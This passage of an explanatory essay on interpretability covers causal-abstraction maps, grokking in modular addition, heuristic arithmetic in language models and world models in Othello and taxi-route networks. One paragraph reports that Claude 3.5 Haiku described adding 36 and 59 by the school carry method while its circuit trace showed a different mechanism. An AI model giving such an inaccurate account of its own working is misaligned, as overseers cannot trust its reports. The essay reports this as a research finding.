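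In another task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The flexible map reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, even though a random network can't do the task. These networks violate the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

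The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar worry. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements any computation. For example, as a stone warms in the sun, someone could label its temperature at nine o'clock "inputs 2, 3 and 4", at ten "partial sum 5" and at eleven "output 9", and claim that the stone has added three numbers.

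David Chalmers answered that the system must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The stone fails this test because a single temperature has no separate parts for the partial sum and the third number. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement, and the theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if every map is allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore says that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, which leaves the problem of deciding which maps to permit.

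### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and they gave more believable results in the experiments. As the largest Pythia model trained, the rotation map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the mango task and came close to perfect only at the end, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations in this case, but they say they can't formally justify the preference. The rotation map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

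Restricting the maps to rotations can also make researchers miss an algorithm that a network is running. Some networks, such as small recurrent networks that have learned to repeat a sequence of symbols, encode information in forms that a rotation can't isolate.

Simple maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They trained a map that rotates the activations and then linearly adjusts just two dimensions, possibly stretching or skewing them. In Pythia-1B, swapping the supposed gender variable then switched the verb between singular and plural.

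The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that influences the number of the verb. The map joins them, so a difference in the first becomes a movement along the second, even though the model doesn't follow the absurd rule. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but the verb direction can be active in ordinary sentences, so checking for activations outside their normal range may not expose the parasite feature.

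The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm, as well as with an implausible one like the rule about women and plural verbs. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. One hypothesis is that it has a variable for the carried 1, which is on for 27 + 64 = 91 and off for 18 + 11 = 29. Patching the variable from the second sum into the first should therefore give 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly richer map did, with high interchange accuracy.

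Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, against about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. They acknowledge that backup components might explain why so little changed. But they were also able to train a map that used the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying never does. The model may well carry in some other way, but the high accuracy of these swaps is poor evidence that it carries.

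### Simplicity, new inputs and usefulness

Scientists in other fields often have several theories that fit the data, and choose between them partly by virtues such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing the same in interpretability. They draw their criteria from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and apply them to clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs. They find that these methods often neglect simplicity, unification (explaining many things with few principles) and appeals to general laws.

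These virtues would help rule out contrived explanations. If two accounts of addition predict the same results from interventions, we should prefer one that covers all pairs of digits together over one that needs a separate rule for each pair. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In the network with two copies of $X$, we couldn't use simplicity to choose between $A$ and $B$. A trained network also may not use the simplest method, so if we prefer simple explanations, we could miss the kind of untidy collection of rules that premise 4 is supposed to exclude.

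Testing the map on new inputs works better against overfitting. In another experiment with the mango task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names. How new the inputs are matters, because the flexible maps did well on unseen sentences that reused the familiar names. Success on new inputs is necessary but not enough, because a parasite feature can also pass such a test. The maps for gender and for the carried one worked on held-out examples, since the directions they joined exist across many inputs.

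To a pragmatist, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a network, even if another works just as well, so there is no need to keep looking for the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms and make identical predictions. *Dead Salmons* expresses sympathy for pragmatism but adds that a useful explanation still needs a comparison with a null model and an estimate of its uncertainty.

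An argument about understanding needs more than a useful explanation, because a claim that a network contains a certain structure can be useful and still false. Premise 4 can hold without a unique explanation, though, as long as every explanation that survives the tests includes the structure. Suppose one account of the adding network places the partial sum in layer 3 and another places it in layer 4. The accounts are incompatible, but in both of them the network computes a partial sum. If a third account fits equally well and has no partial sum, the claim that the network computes one is in doubt. *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, which would let readers check what those explanations have in common.

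### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test whether a method recovers the right explanation by trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know. A random network shows only whether the method finds structure that isn't there, whereas this test also shows whether it misses the real structure or finds the wrong one.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher could compile a program that adds $a$ and $b$ before adding $c$, then give the weights to a colleague who hasn't seen the program. The colleague's method passes if it finds the partial sum $a + b$ in the right place, but if it finds $b + c$, its explanation is false. Methods can do very well on such tests. Méloux and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues, who reported that their automated method "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model.

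Success on a built network may not carry over to a trained one, however. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hand-made network for the task with two pairs of objects. For the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, it has two units:

$$\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1).$$

Both units are 0 if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Together they hold the variable "the first two are the same", and two other units do the same for the second pair. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on this task, they couldn't find any such groups of units. They found the variables only after rotating the activations, because training had spread each variable over many overlapping units. A method that only looks for groups of units would find the variables in the hand-made network but miss them in the trained one.

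InterpBench's developers try to narrow this gap by training networks to follow a chosen circuit instead of compiling the weights directly, which makes the weights more like those of ordinary networks. But the developers still choose the mechanism. A language model that learned arithmetic from web pages was not trained to use a particular mechanism, and it may combine several that benchmark developers did not anticipate.

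The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also includes ordinary pretrained models, and the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B's addition is one of its test cases. Using ordinary models makes the test more realistic, but the carried 1 is only a hypothesis about how Llama adds, so there is no known correct answer to check methods against. If the benchmark ranked methods by interchange accuracy alone, the map that found the parasite feature would rank above the rotations, which found no carry variable.

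## Arithmetic: general rules and collections of heuristics

Researchers have no known correct account of how Llama-3.1-8B adds against which to check their explanations, but they have reconstructed almost completely how a much smaller network does. This network adds modulo a prime number $p$, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of the prime, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network is probably the strongest case so far of researchers finding a general rule inside a model that was trained only to give the right output.

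### From memorised sums to a general method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,800. It soon got all of these right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

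Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and it uses several circles at once. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/p$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, one of these is

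$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Every possible answer $c$ then receives a score, which is roughly

$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

A cosine is never more than 1. Here it equals 1 only if $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, so the right answer gets the highest possible score on every circle.

We can check this by hand for $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. On the first circle, each step is 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven answers on three circles are:

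| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The first circle alone would be enough to pick 2, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer. Other circles put neighbouring numbers far apart, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on another. The trained network relied on five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

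### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence. They first looked for repeating patterns in the numbers that the network assigns to its inputs. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. This shows that the network represents its inputs as points on circles but, like a successful probe, doesn't show that it uses those circles to add.

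The second line of evidence comes from the weights that turn the MLP's activations into scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of these weights. Along those directions, the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$ explain 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. The network therefore computes the angle of the sum, and its last step uses that angle to produce the scores. A version of the formula for $S(c)$ with five adjustable coefficients explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores across all pairs and answers.

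Next, they examined single neurons to see where the products in the trigonometric identities come from. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's activity. The network therefore does most of its computation separately for each frequency.

Finally, they removed parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. If the network were still relying on a memorised table, this edit should have ruined its performance. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing. These results are the evidence for premise 3, that the model uses the structure.

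The network also handles new problems, as premise 5 requires, but only new pairs of the numbers from 0 to 112. It has a separate entry for each of these numbers, and all of them appeared in its training data.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised. The circuit for the general method formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks never generalised. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have taken it for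 a lookup table, although the general method was largely in place.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with perfect accuracy on this task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the method just described, which they call the Clock, and others used one that they call the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. On circle $k$, the score is

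$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. On the first circle with $p = 7$, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right.

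The researchers also used the extra factor to tell the two methods apart. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in that network's scores, and the Clock formula only about 75 per cent. Which method a network learns depends largely on its design. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. As the researchers turned attention down, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. Some networks in between may combine the two methods.

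This matters for premise 4, because circles in the activations fit both accounts. But both methods lay the numbers out on circles and score each answer by its distance from the sum, so we can claim that much even when nobody knows which method a network uses. However, Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. They left the methods of the other networks for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variety of methods.

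Researchers can mistake an orderly method for a messy one, as they did with multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on this task used nearly every frequency, which suggested a far less orderly procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the disorder to the analyses, which had arranged the numbers in the order suited to addition. When each number is instead written as a power of a suitable number and arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies appear again, and the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth power, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat, so 5 is the fifth power and 4 is the fourth. To multiply 5 by 4, add the exponents to get 9, then subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. The third power of 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

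### Many small rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic while training on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that kept 96 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with average values. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in a layer, accounted for most of the circuit's performance.

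Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they can single it out. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, but only 158 also fits the third.

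Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Knocking out all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems it got wrong had more applicable rules, on average, than problems it got right, but the rules' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

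In Pythia's published training snapshots, the rules built up gradually. They were already the main mechanism in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well, and there was no sign of a late switch to a general method like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network.

The rules may be less separate than the word "bag" suggests. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and they acknowledge that this could bias the result. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 also responds to one position on a circle of ten numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites Kantamneni and Tegmark, among others, for the finding that general language models represent numbers on several circles even for ordinary addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of a larger mechanism.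 Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how to describe the same neurons.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers and follow how the substitute's features influence one another.

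The trace showed two parallel pathways. In one, features for rough sizes, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The trace for that conversation showed the same two pathways as before. According to Anthropic, a model learns to describe its working by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence for premise 3, but the false account doesn't show that the model adds badly.

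The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text where no sum was written out. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature and applies the same arithmetic in very different settings.

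*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum, and others that track its remainder on division by numbers such as 2. These experiments used no substitute layers, which makes it less likely that features of this kind belong to the substitute layers instead of the model.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several longer numbers. The activations form ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster splits further according to the carry from the column to the right. Errors are concentrated between clusters. The carry can therefore be decoded from the models' activations, but this doesn't establish whether the models use it.

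GPT-J was released in 2021, Pythia in 2023, and the Llama and Claude models in these experiments in 2024. Much stronger models have come out since, and they may add numbers differently.

### The same skull drawn by two networks

Nikankin and colleagues found untidy mechanisms in models that also make mistakes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that such untidiness need not disappear as models improve. They compare two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

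The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. The researchers trained the second by the usual method to copy the first one's output, and it did so almost perfectly. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so it is easy to see how the networks build up the skull. The bred network produces symmetrical shapes early, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network produces nothing symmetrical until the last layer, and its neurons show a patchwork of stripes and blotches.

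Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the trained network it only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, meaning that the network handles one idea in several separate pieces, and these pieces interfere with features they shouldn't affect.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was also orderly in a way they had missed, as the multiplication case suggests it might be. They examined other directions in the activations and varied many weights at once in random directions, but the difference remained. A stronger objection is that drawing a single skull doesn't require a network to learn what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues concede that training on a great many skulls might lead a network to discover symmetry. The experiment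 also can't show how common fractured and entangled organisation is in language models.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10, in all three trials. They take this as clear evidence that the model uses separate procedures for different objects. But a single procedure would make the same mistake if the words for animals distorted the numbers before the procedure used them. GPT-4 gets both right, but as they point out, we can't tell from its answers whether it now has one procedure or just more separate ones.

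Researchers can answer that question, at least in small models, by examining the model's internals. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained to add both plain numbers and variables that stand for numbers. Just before the final MLP, the model's activations were much more similar for two versions of the same sum than for randomly paired sums, which suggests that it uses one addition circuit for both.

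### Whether a rule or a collection of heuristics is understanding

Beckmann and Queloz count the replacement of memorised sums by a compact rule as principled understanding. If they are right, the network of Nanda and colleagues understands addition modulo 113. But a pocket calculator also applies a compact rule for addition to new sums. Anyone who says the network understands addition must say the same of the calculator or name something else that understanding requires. Discovering the rule for oneself can't be the requirement, since a child who learns to add from a teacher may understand addition perfectly well. A more plausible requirement is that the rule connects to the rest of arithmetic, such as counting and subtraction. The calculator's rule has few such connections and the network's has none. If understanding is a grasp of how things are related, as Grimm holds, the network has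 perhaps a small part of the understanding a child has.

Anyone who thinks that understanding addition requires a compact rule has to explain what a collection of heuristics lacks. The difference is that the school method extends more easily to longer numbers. Claude's two pathways together give the correct sum every time if its estimate is always off by less than 5 and its last digit is always right. But to add two six-digit numbers this way, the model would need an estimate that accurate for a total of up to two million, while the school method only repeats the same step a few more times. Reliance on memorised facts doesn't separate the two, because the school method also uses a memorised table of sums such as 6 + 9 = 15.

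If heuristics can amount to understanding, we need another reason to deny that Block's lookup machine understands. Reuse is a reasonable candidate, since the feature for 6 + 9 is used in sums, tables and citations, while each of Block's stored conversations is used only once. But understanding then comes in degrees and has gaps, and a model that understands addition may still get the next sum wrong. This fits badly with *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, which takes "the model understands" to mean that reverse-engineering the model would justify our trust in it. Llama3-8B's heuristics fail on some problems, so reverse-engineering them would justify only partial trust.

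Kumar and colleagues go further and say that the trained skull network lacks understanding, even though it gets every pixel right, because such a network is a poor starting point for drawing any other face. On this view, understanding depends partly on what a system could learn next, which can't be determined from its present answers or its accuracy on unseen sums. One could test this in a network that adds by measuring how many examples it needs to learn subtraction.

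## Othello and city maps: the dispute over internal world models

A board game gives a network more to track than a sum does, because every move changes the position. Researchers therefore use games to test whether a network trained only to predict sequences also builds a world model. Much of the dispute concerns networks that learned Othello from lists of moves.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

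Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black.

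Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello. The data gave only the square of each move, such as F4, and did not include colours, captures or which squares are neighbours. The idea came from a chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues, whose model predicted legal moves and seemed to track the board, but they had not examined the model's internals.

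Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network, which they called Othello-GPT, one on about 140,000 championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top predicted move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time for the championship version, 0.01 per cent for the random-games version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

To check for memorisation, they trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02 per cent. Memorised games can't explain this result, although the training data may have included some of the same positions, reached through other sequences of moves.

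They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time on the best layer of the network trained on random games, and 9.4 per cent on the best layer of the one trained on championship games. The same kind of probe never got below 25 per cent on a network with random weights, so it wasn't working out the board by itself from traces of the moves in the activations. Linear probes did much worse, with an error that never fell below 20 per cent on the trained networks, compared with about 27 per cent on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

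### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square in the activations. Suppose they turn the white disc next to the empty square black in the row with one black disc, two white ones and an empty square. A black disc on the empty square would then trap nothing in that row, so the network should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal.

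They made the change by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. Editing one layer was not enough because later layers also use information from before the edit, so they repeated the adjustment at each of the following layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so an illegal move in place of a legal one counted as two errors.

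Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors on the altered boards, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

Activation of normally dormant pathways probably does not explain this result, although large edits can have that effect. A network that the edit had merely disrupted would not be expected to predict the legal moves of one particular altered board. The result also meets Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. After the edit, the network represents the wrong board and predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game but legal on that board.

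### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the random-games network represents the board in a much simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought. Linear probes trained to identify whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent on the same network.

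The reason is that the colours swap roles after every move. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

$$c = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum such as $am + bt + d$, and no choice of weights gives that sum the right sign in all four cases, as in the XOR problem. It can still detect empty squares, which make up about 53 per cent of the total. If it identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the result for black and white.

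A probe may therefore fail because of the variables the researcher chose. Black and white are natural categories only for someone looking at the board from outside. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is evidence from outside probing that the model distinguishes "mine" from "yours". They add that the choice of variables can be a matter of taste. If a neuron in a model of gravity held the square of the distance between two bodies, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

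Editing also became simpler with the right variables. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a fixed direction at every layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc in the same way left 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits with directions taken from them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the question to a range of language models, some already trained on ordinary text, and probes them with new methods on both championship and random games.

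### Many local rules

A world model of Othello has to represent both the board and how it changes from one move to the next. Othello-GPT looks much less orderly on the second part. A 2024 analysis, cited in the 2025 planetary-network paper by Vafa and colleagues, found a bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues found in language models doing arithmetic.

One rule in that analysis applies when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. The shift is often right, because the new disc may have captured the discs beside it, and when it is wrong, other rules usually correct the record in later layers. Many neurons in the second half of the network respond to patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. The analysis couldn't rule out that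 the network also has a single compact algorithm.

A programmer would write a neater program that starts with the opening position and updates the board after every move. A transformer can't easily do this. Nanda and colleagues point out that applying the captures one after another would take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has only eight. It has to work out the whole board in a few steps, running many checks in parallel. Even an exact method would then look like many small rules, because each line of each part of the board needs its own check.

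So local rules don't by themselves show that the network lacks a world model. The test is whether the rules together give the right board, and for the random-games network they nearly always do. The stronger evidence against a single mechanism comes from the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. They got similar results when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be right, or only the squares that matter for the legal moves. A cruder rule may be enough to find the legal moves at that stage, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal.

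However, the network still uses the board at that stage. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, the predictions followed the altered board, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task. It may also make a quick guess in its early layers and refine it using the board in later layers.

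### Different histories, same position

Legal moves alone are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without tracking the board.

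Their tests therefore check more than the next move. Suppose each column holds at most three discs, and two boards differ only in the first column, which has one disc on board A and two on board B. Adding one disc to that column is legal on both boards, but adding two is legal only on A, so a test has to check sequences of at least two moves to tell the boards apart.

In both tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent. For the compression test, the researchers take two histories that lead to the same position. The model should accept the same continuations after both. For the distinction test, they take two histories that lead to different positions and find the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after one but not the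 other. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applied its tests to Othello networks and to transformers trained for the study on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", on a map with 4,580 intersections. The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the routes were generated. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

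By the usual standards, the taxi models did extremely well. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of intersections it hadn't seen together. The new tests gave very different results:

| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
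|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which was trained on random games, passes the tests almost perfectly. This result supports the world model hypothesis much more strongly than the paper's general conclusion suggests. The Othello network trained on championship games fails, and so do the taxi models, though the taxi model trained on random walks fails only the compression test. It passes even that test every time when the researchers look just one turn ahead.

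Some of the low scores are weaker evidence against a world model than they appear. A model trained on shortest routes can correctly give a legal detour a probability below 1 per cent, because its training data contain no detours. Its low recall may therefore partly reflect successful training. Expert Othello players likewise avoid many legal moves, and the earlier moves in a game may indicate how strong the players are. A perfect predictor of championship games could therefore make different predictions after two histories that lead to the same board.

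### A taxi model meets a detour

The results on detours are harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues had each taxi model generate a route, but at each step, with some probability, they replaced its choice with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, while keeping the destination reachable. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. This fell to 66 per cent when the probability of a detour was 1 per cent per turn, and to 6 per cent when it was 10 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes every time at 10 per cent, and about half the time at 75 per cent.

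Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a new street only when a route made no sense without one. The map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To test whether occasional wrong directions could produce such a map, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random slips in writing out a correct map don't fully explain the model's errors. The same model handles detours very well, and its representation of the city seems to be good enough for most journeys but wrong in many places.

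In Othello, a detour replaces the network's move with another legal one. The network trained on random games still produced fully legal games at least 96 per cent of the time, however many moves the researchers replaced. For the network trained on championship games, the share of fully legal games fell from 100 to 66 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of moves at random, and to 5 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

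Detours are a much easier test for a network trained on random games, because its training data were full of strange but legal moves. Passing the test shows that the network's internal board doesn't depend on sensible play, but not that the network could handle anything outside its training. The comparison also doesn't show that randomness makes the difference, because the amount of training data also differed. There were over 100 times as many random games as championship games, and the random-walk taxi model learned from about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route one.

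### Teaching a network arbitrary facts about positions

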